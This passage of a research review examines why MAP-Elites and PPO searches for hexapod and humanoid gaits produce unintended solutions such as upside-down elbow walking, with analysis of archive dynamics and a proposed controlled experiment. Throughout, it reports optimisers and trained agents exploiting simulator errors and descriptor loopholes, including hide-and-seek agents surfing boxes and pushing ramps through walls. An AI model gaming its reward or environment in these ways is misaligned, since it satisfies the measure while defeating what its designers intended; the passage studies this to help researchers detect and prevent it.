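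Pouroullis, Blore and colleagues, in *Automating Damage Recovery in a Legged Robot* (2025), kept the three rules and applied them to five types of controller, including neural networks that have no planned foot paths. One of the five restarts a leg's movement each time its foot lands. All six feet touch the ground when a trial begins, so all six legs would start together and the robot would hop. The team made hopping less likely, though still possible, by delaying each leg's first movement by an offset that the search could adjust. They also limited that controller to one cycle per second because faster gaits overload the robot's motors. This limit rules out every faster gait, including any that the motors might have managed with a small enough movement.

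Some safety rules depend on the robot's location rather than its posture. *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity* (Lim, Reichenbach and Cully, 2022) describes a method that lets a hexapod build its archive while moving around a space with obstacles. Before each trial, a learned model predicts where a candidate gait will take the robot, and the basic version of the method rejects any gait expected to end in a dangerous region. Because the check depends on the robot's current position, a gait that is too risky beside a wall can be accepted in the middle of the room, so the method rejects fewer usable gaits than a fixed rule would. However, the check gives little indication of whether the robot is upright.

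Rules like these suggest that researchers had met such gaits or expected to meet them, but they do not show how often the gaits occur. Mailer and colleagues built 40 archives with 40 million trials each but do not report how many trials ended under any of the three rules. That count would have taken almost no effort to record, and it would show how often one search on one robot runs into body contact and leg collisions.

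### Leaving odd gaits out of the model or the descriptor

Researchers can also choose a model in which odd gaits cannot occur. Chatzilygeroudis, Tsakonas and Vrahatis, in *Evolving Dynamic Locomotion Policies in Minutes* (2023), simulated the four-legged robot ANYmal as a single rigid body with massless legs. The user fixes when each foot is on the ground, and the model does not allow a foot to slip, so the simulated robot cannot walk on its elbows or drag a foot. The search can only find variations on the stepping pattern that the user has specified, such as a trot or a jump. To stop the algorithm from diverging, the team also added terms to the score that keep the body near its normal height and orientation.

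They also chose the descriptor to avoid clutter. They argue that sorting gaits by the robot's final position would fill an archive with controllers that barely move, so they sorted by direction of travel and kept the fastest gait in each direction. They acknowledge that some of the slow behaviours might matter for a robot that has to adapt quickly.

Norstein and colleagues found that archives with beam length in the descriptor were the most useful for building real robots, because they offered more designs that resembled one another and because the descriptor could limit the search to linkages the team could build on its robot. A gait archive could treat posture the same way. If it recorded body tilt alongside the duty factors, an engineer could limit the grid to upright gaits, or keep upside-down gaits in separate cells in case the robot lost a leg. But each extra dimension multiplies the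 number of cells.

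## What the algorithm's rules predict for extreme cells

Rules about posture, collisions or speed keep odd gaits out by changing the search problem. Without such rules, the basic steps of MAP-Elites imply that odd gaits should gather in the extreme cells at the edges and corners of the grid, where some duty factors are close to 0 or 1 and few ordinary gaits fit. But the same steps also support an opposite prediction, that an archive resists exploits better than a search for speed alone.

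### Each cell as a separate problem

Only a faster controller can replace an elite. If enough trials land in a cell, its elite therefore approaches the solution of a constrained optimisation problem:

$$x_c^{*} = \arg\max_{x} f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad b(x) \in c$$

Here x is a controller, f(x) is the distance it covers, b(x) is its six measured duty factors, and c is the cell. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) also defines an elite as the best solution in its region of the behaviour space.

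This problem does not include posture. If both intended and unintended gaits satisfy the constraint, the cell keeps the faster one. If no intended gait satisfies it, only an unintended gait can fill the cell, and a longer search only makes the cell more likely to fill and then makes the unintended gait faster.

The cell where all six duty factors are 0.5 is fairly safe from unintended gaits. The tripod gait falls in that cell, so an upside-down robot that tapped the floor half the time would have to outperform a good walker to take it. The all-zero cell is much more exposed, because an upright robot could enter it only with very brief taps of its feet, if at all.

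The prediction is less obvious for the opposite corner, where all six duty factors are 1. A robot that never lifts a foot can move forward only by sliding its feet. But if the code rounds to the nearest of the five values, each foot may leave the floor for up to an eighth of the trial, so a robot that quickly lifted one leg at a time would also fall in this cell. The archive would keep whichever robot was faster. That could be a slider that gained its speed from badly simulated friction, and a simulator exploit would then take a cell that an intended gait could have filled.

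Under the pseudocode that Mouret and Clune published, even a robot that finished behind its starting point would fill an empty cell, so a very rare error can permanently fill one. Suppose that for one controller in ten million, the contact test records no foot contact although the robot is walking normally. A run of 40 million trials would contain about four such errors on average, and the chance of at least one is about 98%. If no correctly measured gait can reach the all-zero cell, it stays empty until one of these errors fills it. A search for speed alone would keep the same controller only if it were the fastest.

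### Equal offspring for fast and slow elites

After an odd gait enters the archive, the algorithm keeps choosing it as a parent. Cully and colleagues gave every elite the same chance of being copied. Dividing 40 million trials by about 13,000 filled cells gives an average of roughly 3,000 copies per cell over the whole run, about 500 of them identical to their parent. A cell that fills early gets more than the average because it shares the trials with fewer others, and one that fills halfway through gets about 1,500.

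Under these rules, the elbow gait had as many offspring as the fastest tripod gait while both were in the archive. Conventional searches often draw two members of the population at random and copy the faster one. A gait slower than 99% of the population then gets about a fiftieth of the average number of offspring, and its line probably dies out within a few generations.

The search effort in a region of the archive therefore depends on how many of its cells are full, not on speed. If a run early on filled all 265 cells that leave the hexapod at most two feet to walk on, about 2% of its trials, or some 800,000, would start from a parent in one of them. Dividing the low end of each duty factor into finer steps would raise that number, even with the same robot and fitness function.

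In MAP-Elites, pressure towards extreme gaits comes only from the rule that an empty cell accepts anything. The algorithm copies a gait in a sparse corner of the grid no more often than one in the middle. Mouret and Clune contrast MAP-Elites with novelty search with local competition, an earlier quality-diversity algorithm that gives solutions credit for being far from their 15 nearest neighbours in behaviour, which favours gaits in sparse corners.

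Giving every parent an equal chance of selection is a design choice, and other selection rules could produce more or fewer odd gaits. Mouret and Clune suggest favouring parents next to empty cells, although their preliminary trials of such biases did not improve results. This bias would send more trials to the edge of the filled region, where unintended gaits are most likely if the constraint argument is right. Cully and Demiris (2017), in *Quality and Diversity Optimization*, tested several quality-diversity algorithms in three scenarios, and a new selection mechanism did better than all the alternatives they tested.

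### How an odd gait can seed nearby cells

Copies of an odd gait matter most if they land in other cells. The all-zero cell has six neighbours, each with one leg at a duty factor of 0.25. If a mutated copy of an elbow walker let one foot brush the floor for a fifth of the trial, it would land in one of them, assuming the code rounds to the nearest value. If that cell were empty or held a slow belly slider, the copy would probably take it, and its own copies could then spread to the next cells. The spread should stop where upright gaits become faster, leaving a patch of upside-down gaits around the corner of the grid. Anyone with a finished archive could look for this patch by replaying the gaits and recording the tilt of the body.

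In Mouret and Clune's neural-network experiment, many of the best elites had a good parent a moderate distance away in the archive, not in the next cell. The researchers also traced the full ancestry of four elites, and all four descended from the same randomly generated network. An early solution can thus have descendants in widely separated cells. However, four lineages are a small sample, and the networks recognised patterns rather than controlling a robot.

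The hexapod's all-zero cell may have filled in stages, through a series of gaits that used the feet less and less. Or a single mutation may have flipped the robot over, since a small change in leg timing can decide whether a robot falls. The elbow gait's ancestry would settle the question, but the published accounts do not include it.

Vassiliades and Mouret investigated what elites in different cells have in common. They expected good solutions to share many parameter values even when they behave differently, because a trait such as good balance helps in many cells. They give the example of a high-frequency oscillation common to all fast walkers. An exploit could spread in the same way. If the simulator handled fast oscillations badly, its error would raise the scores of gaits across the archive.

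Vassiliades and Mouret measured the average distance from each elite's parameter values to those of its nearest neighbour, and the average similarity of all pairs of elites. In a mathematical test function and a simulated arm, the elites moved closer to their nearest neighbours and became more alike overall, which suggests a single family of solutions. In a version of the hexapod task with 500,000 trials per run, the nearest neighbours also moved closer together, but overall similarity did not rise. Vassiliades and Mouret conclude that the hexapod's elites seem to be split into several clusters.

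Upright and upside-down gaits could belong to different clusters, although the measurements do not show what kind of gait each cluster contains. If the two kinds are in separate clusters, a mutation would rarely turn an upright gait into an upside-down one, but after the first success, small changes could produce more upside-down gaits and fill their part of the grid. If upside-down gaits are instead close variants of upright ones, the search would keep rediscovering them, and their presence would vary less from run to run.

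Their proposed mutation method gives odd elites a further way to affect the search. It shifts a parent x_i along the line that connects it to another elite x_j:

$$x' = x_i + \sigma_1 N(0, I) + \sigma_2 (x_j - x_i)\,N(0,1)$$

The first random term makes a small independent change to every parameter, and the second moves the copy a random distance towards or away from x_j. Vassiliades and Mouret set σ₁ to 0.01 and σ₂ to 0.2, and they choose both elites at random with equal chances. An upside-down gait would therefore influence copies of other gaits as often as it was copied itself. The method filled about 7,300 of 10,000 cells in the hexapod task, compared with about 6,700 for ordinary mutation, but brought little gain in speed.

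How easily an odd gait spreads depends on what mutations do to it, which researchers can measure. In *Evolvability signatures of generative encodings*, Tarapore and Mouret (2015) made many mutated copies of a hexapod controller and recorded each copy's relative change in fitness, (F′ − F)/F, and how much the robot's behaviour changed. They compared five ways of encoding controllers and found that these measurements were related to how many generations the robots needed to recover from damage. The same procedure applied to the elbow gait would show how many of its mutated copies stay on their backs, how fast they move and which cells they reach.

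### Stepping stones round an easy exploit

The opposite prediction starts from the fact that a search for speed alone can settle on a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves even though better ones exist elsewhere. An easy exploit can be a local optimum. Boldi and Spector (2023) illustrate this kind of trap with mazes, where a robot scored on its straight-line distance to the goal gets stuck because the way out first leads it further from the goal.

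An archive can keep stepping stones, which are solutions that do badly now but lead to better ones. Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020) give an example from walking. A controller that makes the robot turn right is useless for going forward, but a mutated copy may go straight. A search that scores only forward movement would discard the turning controller, whereas an archive sorted by direction would store it. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019), which describes an algorithm that generates its own training problems, adds that stepping stones need not increasingly resemble the final solution and that nobody knows them in advance. This is a reason to keep solutions of every type, including ones with no obvious use.

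Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019), in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, tested the stepping-stone idea on images. Users of an earlier system had bred images over many generations by picking the ones they liked, and the task was to recreate those images. A search that scored only similarity to the target tended to discard the intermediate images it needed. MAP-Elites kept each of them in its own niche and matched the targets far better. This is a fairly clean test of stepping stones, but image matching involves no simulated physics to exploit, so it cannot show whether protected niches also help a search avoid exploits.

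Studies of robots give more direct evidence. In *The Role of Stepping Stones in MAP-Elites*, Nadizar, Rusin and colleagues (2025) mapped each search on a robot navigation task as a network of solutions and looked for solutions that lay on many of the paths between others (high betweenness centrality). They found clearer evidence of stepping stones in MAP-Elites than in a genetic algorithm, a standard evolutionary search, especially for more direct encodings, in which each number controls one thing. The hexapod's 36 numbers are an encoding of this kind. *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics* (2020) compared the ancestors of evolved modular robots and found that those in MAP-Elites were more varied and performed better than those in two searches that selected for speed.

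*AI-GAs* (2019) uses the term *goal switching* for the movement of solutions between cells, in which a solution that arose for one purpose turns out to serve another and its descendants develop in the new cell. The paper reports that goal switching was essential for avoiding local optima in an experiment that generated recognisable images. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) notes that quality-diversity search has found better single solutions than conventional search in many experiments, but says only that wider exploration may be the reason.

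These results support the opposite prediction only where the exploit scores lower than the best legitimate gait. There, an archive can lead the search past the exploit to a better gait. If the exploit has the highest score, a search that is better at escaping local optima is also better at finding the exploit. The flip that precedes elbow walking may need a stepping stone, since a robot that has only half turned over probably moves badly. A search that selects only for speed would discard that gait, but MAP-Elites could store it and mutate it further.

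One of Mouret and Clune's experiments suggests that an exploit can spread through part of an archive without filling it. They evolved soft robots inside a block of 10 × 10 × 10 voxels (small cubes) and sorted them by the share of the block they filled and by their share of stiff, bone-like material. The robots in one narrow strip of the archive, where about 7% of the block was full, were unusually fast. All of them were upright sheets one voxel wide, which performed better because of what Mouret and Clune call a quirk of the simulator. They do not explain the quirk or test a sheet in reality, but their description fits a simulator exploit.

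The sheets spread along the whole strip, from robots made entirely of muscle to robots made mostly of bone. But a flat sheet one voxel wide contains at most 100 of the 1,000 voxels, so no sheet could occupy a cell where more than 10% of the block was full. The descriptor therefore kept this shape out of at least nine-tenths of the archive, although a related error could still have helped thicker robots. A different descriptor, such as average speed and step rate, would not have limited the sheets in this way.

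### An upright and an inverted gait under both searches

A small invented example shows how both predictions can hold. Suppose a robot has only four gaits, which fall into three cells:

| Gait | Cell | Simulated speed |
|---|---|---|
| Upright shuffle | high foot contact | 0.10 m/s |
| Upright stumble | medium foot contact | 0.05 m/s |
| Upright trot | medium foot contact | 0.30 m/s |
| Inverted crawl | no foot contact | 0.20 m/s |

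Both searches start with the shuffle. The search for speed keeps one controller and replaces it only with a faster copy, while MAP-Elites follows its usual rules. Suppose a mutation can turn the shuffle into the stumble or the crawl, and the stumble into the trot, but can make no other changes.

The search for speed rejects the stumble because it is slower than the shuffle, so it never reaches the trot. It eventually ends with only the crawl, an unintended gait. MAP-Elites stores the stumble because the medium-contact cell is empty, and keeps copying it until one copy is a trot, which replaces it in the cell. The final archive holds the shuffle, the trot and the crawl. Only the crawl is unintended, and the fastest gait is the trot, which is upright.

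Now suppose that a mutation can also turn the shuffle directly into the trot, and does so three times as often as it produces the crawl. On average, three out of four searches for speed find the trot first and stay there, and the fourth ends with the crawl, so 25% of their results are unintended. MAP-Elites still finishes with the same three gaits, so 33% of its archive is unintended.

If u of an archive's m filled cells hold unintended gaits, and a search for speed ends on one with probability p, the archive has the higher share of unintended gaits when u/m > p. The choice of grid affects u/m but not p, which depends on how easily mutations lead to the exploit and how fast the exploit is. A comparison on one robot with one grid therefore cannot show whether diversity pressure generally produces more or fewer exploits.

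The example exaggerates the difference because real evolutionary searches keep a population, in which a stumbling gait may survive long enough to evolve into the trot.

If the crawl's simulated speed rises to 0.40 m/s, perhaps because the simulator lets the elbows grip too well, a search for speed that finds the crawl never leaves it, even if mutations could lead back to the trot. The archive still gives the crawl only one cell, but that cell now holds the fastest gait. A user who takes the fastest gait therefore gets the exploit from either search, though a user who wants a varied set loses only one entry.

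### How strongly each search selects simulator errors

Even without a major bug, the number of trials affects how much the winning scores overstate a robot's real speed. A simulated speed is the real speed plus an error. Among controllers that would be equally fast in reality, the one with the most favourable error wins.

Suppose that the errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The chance that one draw exceeds kσ falls roughly as e^(−k²/2). The largest of n draws should therefore lie near the value of k for which n·e^(−k²/2) equals 1, which gives

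$$E_{\max} \approx \sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$$

Each of the 40 million trials lands in some cell, so the 13,000 filled cells average about 3,000 trials each, and the formula gives an error of about 4.0σ for a typical elite. If a search spent all 40 million trials on one target, the winner's error would be about 5.9σ. The formula slightly overestimates both errors, which are closer to 3.6σ and 5.6σ, but the gap is about 2σ either way. If σ were 0.02 m/s, the formula would put the typical elite's recorded speed about 0.08 m/s too high and the winner's about 0.12 m/s too high.

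Spreading the trials over many cells therefore weakens the selection of errors within each cell, but it doesn't reduce the largest error in the archive. If all controllers were equally fast in reality, the largest of the 40 million errors would win its cell, so the archive would contain an error of 5.9σ too. More generally, the controller with the highest measured speed in a run always stays in the archive, along with any error that raised its measurement, so the archive doesn't protect someone who picks its fastest gait. Retests of archived gaits show how much of their measured speed came from such errors.

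Each assumption behind the calculation fails to some extent. Real speeds differ within a cell, which weakens the effect because a controller can win by being fast as well as lucky. If real speeds also followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3σ, the error of a typical elite would fall from 4.0σ to about 1.3σ, and that of the single winner from 5.9σ to about 1.9σ.

The number of trials per cell also varies widely because offspring do not spread evenly over the grid, even though parents have nearly equal numbers of them. A corner cell that few mutations can reach might receive only 100 trials, for which the formula gives 3.0σ. Lucky errors may therefore inflate scores less in extreme cells than in crowded ones. The problem in extreme cells is the constraint, which can exclude every intended gait before speeds are compared.

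The draws are not independent, because copies resemble their parents. A controller that benefits from an error passes much of it on, and later mutations can increase it step by step, so the search may end up with larger errors than random draws would produce. Similar controllers also give the search fewer different errors to choose from, which has the opposite effect. The formula is not very sensitive to the number of draws, so leaving out the one copy in six that is identical to its parent barely changes the result.

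The normal distribution is the least safe assumption, because it makes very large errors extremely rare. A collision bug that throws a robot several metres does not come from the same distribution as a slight friction error. Suppose instead that the chance of an error larger than x falls as 1/x³. The largest of n errors then grows with the cube root of n, and a search with 40 million trials at one target would select an error about 24 times as large as that of a typical elite with 3,000 trials, compared with about 1.5 times under the normal distribution. Dividing the trials among cells would then keep the typical elite's recorded speed much closer to its real speed, but the largest error would still be in the archive as the fastest gait in its cell.

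## Controlled comparisons in simulation

Researchers have compared MAP-Elites with other methods on simulated hexapods and compared different descriptors with one another. They designed these comparisons to answer other questions, so the results are only indirect evidence on whether odd gaits are concentrated in extreme cells and whether an archive helps the search get past easy exploits.

### Random sampling on the same grid

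Cully and colleagues compared MAP-Elites with random sampling on the simulated hexapod. Both methods used the same controller, fitness and duty-factor grid, and both kept the fastest controller found for each cell. They differed only in that MAP-Elites mutated controllers already in the archive, while random sampling drew each one from scratch. The team ran each method eight times, with 20 million trials per run.

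| Median of eight runs | MAP-Elites | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Cells filled after 1 million trials | 10,670 (68%) | 5,928 (38%) |
| Cells filled after 20 million trials | 12,968 (83%) | 8,624 (55%) |
| Mean speed of the stored gaits | 0.22 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| Speed of the fastest gait | 0.40 m/s | 0.21 m/s |

Random controllers filled more than half of the grid. Only 4,096 cells have all six duty factors above 0, so at least 4,528 of the cells that random controllers filled have at least one leg with a duty factor of 0. Random motor patterns on this robot therefore commonly produce a foot that hardly touches the floor, even without search pressure towards extremes. By the same arithmetic, MAP-Elites filled at least 8,872 cells with one or more legs at 0, and at least 2,728 with two or more.

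These figures do not show whether MAP-Elites filled the most extreme cells. It left about 2,660 cells empty, or 17% of the grid. These could include all 265 cells that leave the robot at most two feet to walk on, so the search may have found no such gaits. The main experiments used twice as many trials and still ended with about 13,000 filled cells, so more trials would probably not have filled many of the rest.

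The eight MAP-Elites runs filled almost the same number of cells, with most runs filling between 12,892 and 13,018. The team did not report whether the runs filled the same cells. A list of the cells filled in every run would show which extreme behaviors the robot's body makes easy to reach and which depend on luck.

The difference in speed shows how much MAP-Elites gains by building on stored gaits. The randomly filled cells had a mean speed of 0.06 m/s, close to that of the handwritten tripod gait on a damaged robot, so many of them probably held robots that barely moved. The comparison does not measure the effect of demanding diversity, because both methods sorted their gaits into the same cells. The team did not record how many random controllers turned the robot over, which could have provided a useful baseline.

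### Upside-down walking without an archive

Upside-down walking also appeared in a search without an archive. Brych and Cully (2020), in *Competitiveness of MAP-Elites against Proximal Policy Optimization on Locomotion Tasks*, compared MAP-Elites with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning method. PPO trains one neural network to maximise one reward. The network acts with some randomness, and training makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected, while limiting how much the network's behaviour changes in each update. PPO has no behaviour descriptor, and its training does not reward finding different ways of walking.

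Brych and Cully modelled their simulated robot on the 2015 hexapod but used a different physics engine, DART. The task was to walk as far as possible along one axis in 5 seconds. MAP-Elites evolved the weights of neural networks the same sizes as PPO's and sorted the networks by the six duty factors, with four or five intervals per leg. To make the comparison fair, Brych and Cully rewrote PPO to run on the same simulation, and they compared its network with the best network in the archive.

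The first set of experiments used open-loop controllers, which received no information about the robot. Each controller was a network that took only the time within a one-second cycle as input and returned a target angle for each of the 18 joints. Like the 2015 controller, these networks repeated a fixed pattern.

Brych and Cully put more effort into tuning PPO because it performed worse. They tried 370 configurations of PPO and 220 of MAP-Elites, then ran the best ones 20 times each for 255 million simulation frames, or about 766,000 trials. Over the whole study, they used 620 billion frames for PPO and 500 billion for MAP-Elites.

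The best MAP-Elites configuration reached a median of 3 m, compared with 1.5 m for PPO (p = 0.00014). The best network in the first generation of MAP-Elites walked more than 1.5 m, further than many PPO configurations got in their entire runs.

PPO's open-loop gaits "quite often" flipped the robot onto its back and made it walk upside down. Brych and Cully call this the "tip-over" gait and describe it as an easily found local optimum. They trace it to the robot model, in which the lower legs extend above the knees, so the robot can walk on these extensions when it is on its back. Their example from MAP-Elites is a gait they call "aspiring bipedal", which suggests a robot that nearly walks on two legs.

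This is the best evidence against the claim that upside-down gaits come from diversity pressure. PPO's reward did not favour keeping the feet off the floor, yet PPO found much the same solution as the elbow-walking hexapod. A body that can walk either way up and a score that counts only distance were enough to produce it. If the 2015 model had similar extensions above its knees, they would also help explain how it could walk on its elbows.

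PPO often converged on the upside-down gait, while MAP-Elites went on to find gaits that covered twice the distance. This fits the prediction that an archive can help a search get past an easy exploit.

Brych and Cully compared only the best gait in each archive, so the number of upside-down gaits that MAP-Elites also found is unknown and could be large. They describe one final archive from their later experiments as holding 4,096 individuals. The grid has four intervals for each of six legs, which makes 4,096 cells. If the figure counts stored gaits and not cells, every cell was full, including the one for the least contact on all six legs. If the four intervals are equal, a foot in that cell can touch the ground for up to a quarter of the trial, so the gait stored there might be upside down or a fast bound on the feet.

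There is also no count of PPO's upside-down gaits, and "quite often" could mean a third of the runs or nearly all of them. Counting them would have meant watching 20 videos for each final configuration.

The later experiments used closed-loop controllers, in which a network received the current angles of the 18 joints and chose the next target angles. Brych and Cully tested 50 configurations of each method, then ran each method's best configuration 20 times for 1.6 billion frames. MAP-Elites reached a median of about 6.9 m and PPO about 6.6 m (p = 0.0006). PPO improved faster at first and then levelled off. By the end, between 3 and 25 of the 4,096 cells in each archive held controllers that beat PPO's median.

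PPO's gaits changed greatly with these controllers. Brych and Cully mention very fast gaits, including a gallop, but do not mention upside-down walking. If the robot did stop flipping, diversity pressure cannot be the cause, because PPO had none in either case. The information a controller receives may affect the number of upside-down gaits as much as the search method does.

The closed-loop distances should also be checked for simulator exploits. A robot that covers 6.9 m in 5 seconds moves at about 1.4 m/s, more than three times the best simulated speed in the 2015 archives. The 2015 controller could move each joint only once per second, so a faster rhythm might account for the difference. But both methods may also have exploited the same error in the simulated motors or floor. Brych and Cully left tests on a physical robot for future work.

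Even with a count of flipped gaits, the comparison would not isolate the effect of diversity pressure, because PPO and MAP-Elites differ in other ways. PPO receives a reward at every frame, whereas MAP-Elites uses only the total distance. PPO explores by randomising the robot's actions, and MAP-Elites by mutating the weights of a deterministic network. PPO also keeps changing a single network and may be unable to undo a bad change, while the best gait in an archive can only be replaced by a faster one. Any of these differences could explain why the PPO-trained robot got stuck on its back. An evolutionary search that mutated a population of networks and selected only for speed would have been a closer comparison.

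### Twelve descriptors for the same robot

The choice of descriptor determines where an upside-down gait ends up in an archive and whether anyone would notice it. Cully and colleagues built archives of the simulated hexapod with twelve sets of descriptors. They chose eleven deliberately, including the duty factors, and made the twelfth by drawing six measures at random from the 63 in the others. They built eight archives for each deliberate set and 20 for the random one, with 3 million trials per archive.

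The formulas can be used to calculate each descriptor's value for an upside-down robot. The table's last column gives the median speed a simulated robot with a missing leg reached after 150 trials with gaits from the archive.

| Descriptor | What an upside-down robot would record | Speed after damage |
|---|---|---|
| Duty factor | 0 for every leg | 0.277 m/s |
| Body orientation | the same as an upright robot that leans or rocks | 0.274 m/s |
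| Direction of movement along three axes | nothing distinctive | 0.264 m/s |
| Energy used by each leg | ordinary leg use | 0.274 m/s |
| Each leg's share of the energy | ordinary leg use | 0.273 m/s |
| Deviation from a straight, steady path | possibly a large change in height during the flip | 0.287 m/s |
| Force of each leg on the ground | 0 for every leg, if only the feet count | 0.299 m/s |
| Each leg's share of the ground force | no defined value, if only the feet count | 0.266 m/s |
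| Angle of each lower leg (pitch, roll or yaw, in three separate sets) | no defined value, if only the feet count | 0.271, 0.268 and 0.255 m/s |
| Six random measures | depends on the draw | 0.274 m/s |

This measure of body orientation would not reveal a flip. It records how often the body's pitch, roll and yaw are positive and how often they are negative, ignoring angles smaller than 0.9 degrees. A robot that has rolled by 175 degrees has a positive roll, just like one that leans by 5 degrees. If the angles run from −180 to 180 degrees, the roll of an upside-down robot that rocks from side to side jumps between the two ends of the range, changing sign with each rock as it does for an upright robot that rocks around 0.

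An archive sorted this way could contain upside-down gaits in ordinary-looking cells, where nobody would have reason to watch them. In the duty-factor grid, the elbow gait was at least in a cell where it stood out. None of the 63 measures directly records which way up the robot is. A suitable measure would be the cosine of the angle between the body's upward axis and the vertical, averaged over the trial. It is 1 for a level, upright robot and −1 for one lying flat on its back.

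The energy descriptors would not reveal the flip either, but they would describe the gait more accurately, because a leg that pushes an upside-down robot along uses energy even if its foot never touches the floor. They can still be misleading, because a leg that waves in the air uses energy without helping the robot move.

Some descriptors are undefined for a robot whose feet never touch the ground. The lower-leg angles are averages over the steps in which the leg touches the ground, so if there are no such steps, the formula divides zero by zero. The same happens to each leg's share of the total ground force when that total is zero. Depending on its code, the program might then discard the gait or store it in an arbitrary cell, which would be a measurement artefact.

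A corner cell can also mean something different when the descriptor is each leg's share of the energy. The six shares must add up to 1, so if the program rounds each share to the nearest of the five grid values, the cell with six zeros can never fill, because every share would have to be below an eighth. If it rounds down, a gait that uses all six legs equally lands in that cell, since each share is one sixth.

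To test recovery, the team removed each leg of the simulated robot in turn and let it choose gaits from the archive. After 17 trials, the median speed was 0.241 m/s with duty factors, 0.232 m/s with random measures, and lowest, at 0.204 m/s, with each leg's share of the ground force. The ground-force descriptor was also less reliable, with its slowest recoveries around 0.08 m/s, compared with 0.19 m/s for duty factors. After 150 trials, the differences were smaller, and every descriptor still led to faster gaits than the handwritten tripod gait.

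Recovery therefore depended little on the descriptor, and closing the loophole that let in the elbow gait might not have hurt recovery much. Sorting gaits by energy would have given almost the same speed after 150 trials. However, an archive could support good recovery and still contain thousands of unintended gaits, because the robot tries only a few of the gaits in it. The team did not report how many gaits in any of these archives were upside down.

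### What more recent comparisons count

Recent studies mostly report coverage and the score of the best gait. *Time to Play*, for example, treats coverage as the main result in its ant task. Daly and colleagues came closer to a fair test of diversity pressure by giving a conventional single-objective optimiser and a quality-diversity search the same number of trials on the same soft robot. But they measured how well the gaits transferred between six types of terrain and did not count the unintended ones.

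High coverage can be a sign that a search has failed. *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes PPGA, an algorithm that combines PPO with an archive. In one experiment on a simulated humanoid, the researchers replaced PPO with another learning method, and the archive filled completely but contained no high-performing gaits. They attribute this to a runaway step size, which produced highly random controllers that landed in distant cells by chance.

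PPGA also provides the closest existing test of diversity pressure. The researchers sorted the humanoid's gaits by the contact of its two feet on a grid of 100 cells, and compared three versions:

- The full algorithm filled 98.67% of the cells, and its best gait earned a reward of 9,677.
- A version that followed only the gradient of the reward, and ignored foot contact when it chose a direction, filled 32.06% of the cells and reached 9,653.
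- Ordinary PPO, with its intermediate controllers stored in an archive, filled less than 1% of the cells and reached 9,651.

The coverage given for ordinary PPO, 0.08%, must be a mistake or use a different scale, since one filled cell is 1% of this grid. It is still clear that adding the foot-contact measures greatly increased the variety of gaits and barely changed the best score. The version that ignored foot contact still had some pressure towards diversity, because it favoured changes that improved the archive. The researchers did not classify the gaits, so the test cannot show whether the additional variety came from ordinary walking or from stranger gaits.

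*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in AI systems, including one from Batra and colleagues, who developed PPGA. They removed the usual rule that ends a trial when the humanoid's torso drops too low, to see what PPGA would find. They had assumed that a foot-contact value of 0 was unreachable, but the humanoid immediately fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, with its feet barely touching the ground and its torso and hands in the air.

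The humanoid is a second robot for which a quality-diversity search found a gait without foot contact that its designers had thought impossible. Dharna and colleagues note the similarity to the hexapod and discuss the gait among cases in which an agent exploited weaknesses in its environment. However, sliding on the hips does not obviously require an error in the physics, so this may be another descriptor loophole. They do not describe a run of ordinary PPO without the height rule, which might also have learned to slide on its hips, just as ordinary PPO flipped the hexapod.

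Dharna and colleagues also describe simulator exploits in a reinforcement-learning system without an archive, in which Baker and colleagues trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" to the hiders' shelter, which worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the ground. The hiders learned to push ramps through the walls of the play area.

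The one recent comparison that counts exploits involves a hockey video game, not walking robots. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained simulated players to score against the goalkeeper in a development version of *NHL 26*. In 20 independent runs of an ordinary reinforcement-learning method, the player always learned one of two ways of scoring. The team then trained players one after another and gave each no reward for taking the same type of shot as an earlier player within 2 metres of that player's usual position. In each of two experiments, the first ten players found both original strategies and eight others.

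When the team first showed such results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found. Requiring variety therefore uncovered more exploits, but it may not have increased the proportion of strategies that were exploits. Fuchs and colleagues did not say which strategies were exploits, to avoid helping players cheat, so readers cannot tell whether the two original strategies were exploits. If both were, every ordinary run ended in an exploit, and exploits could have made up a smaller share of the more varied set.

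### An experiment to isolate diversity pressure

A test on walking robots would need to change the demand for diversity and keep everything else the same. It should also separate the effect of protecting slow gaits from the effect of setting aside cells for gaits with almost no foot contact. Four versions of the hexapod experiment would distinguish these effects, all with the same robot, controller, starting position and number of trials:

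- MAP-Elites with the usual duty-factor grid;
- MAP-Elites with a grid for the energy used by each leg, which protects different types of gait but does not ask for an absence of foot contact;
- MAP-Elites with a sham grid, in which an arbitrary calculation on the controller's 36 numbers decides the cell;
- random sampling, to measure how often controllers flip the robot without any selection.

The sham grid turns the algorithm into a search for speed. Because a mutated copy can land in any cell, the descendants of a fast gait can spread through the archive and replace slower ones. The number of cells and the mutations stay the same, and every parent is still equally likely to be chosen, so the comparison avoids the many differences between MAP-Elites and PPO.

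The researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as unintended. They could, for example, flag any gait in which the body's upward axis points below the horizontal for more than half of the trial. This would catch flipped robots but miss other unintended gaits. Fuchs and colleagues point out that exploits are hard to define before anyone has seen them, so people should also watch a random sample of gaits from each version without knowing which version produced them. The researchers would still need to check the simulated physics to separate descriptor loopholes from simulator exploits.

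It would be useful to report the share of all trials that flip the robot, the share of stored gaits that do, and the share of runs in which the fastest gait does. Comparing the first two would show whether selection favours upside-down gaits or only stores them about as often as mutation produces them. The third is the fairest measure for someone who wants only one gait. Gaits in the same archive share ancestors, so the researchers should treat each run, rather than each gait, as an independent result.

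The main difficulty is the number of runs needed. If one run in ten ends with an upside-down gait, estimating that rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 runs of each version. At 40 million trials per run, each version would have taken the team's 2015 computer more than five years. At 3 million trials, each run would take about a day. Cully and colleagues have already built 108 archives of that length for their descriptor comparison, so the shorter experiment is realistic. A few full-length runs could show whether the shorter ones fill fewer extreme cells.

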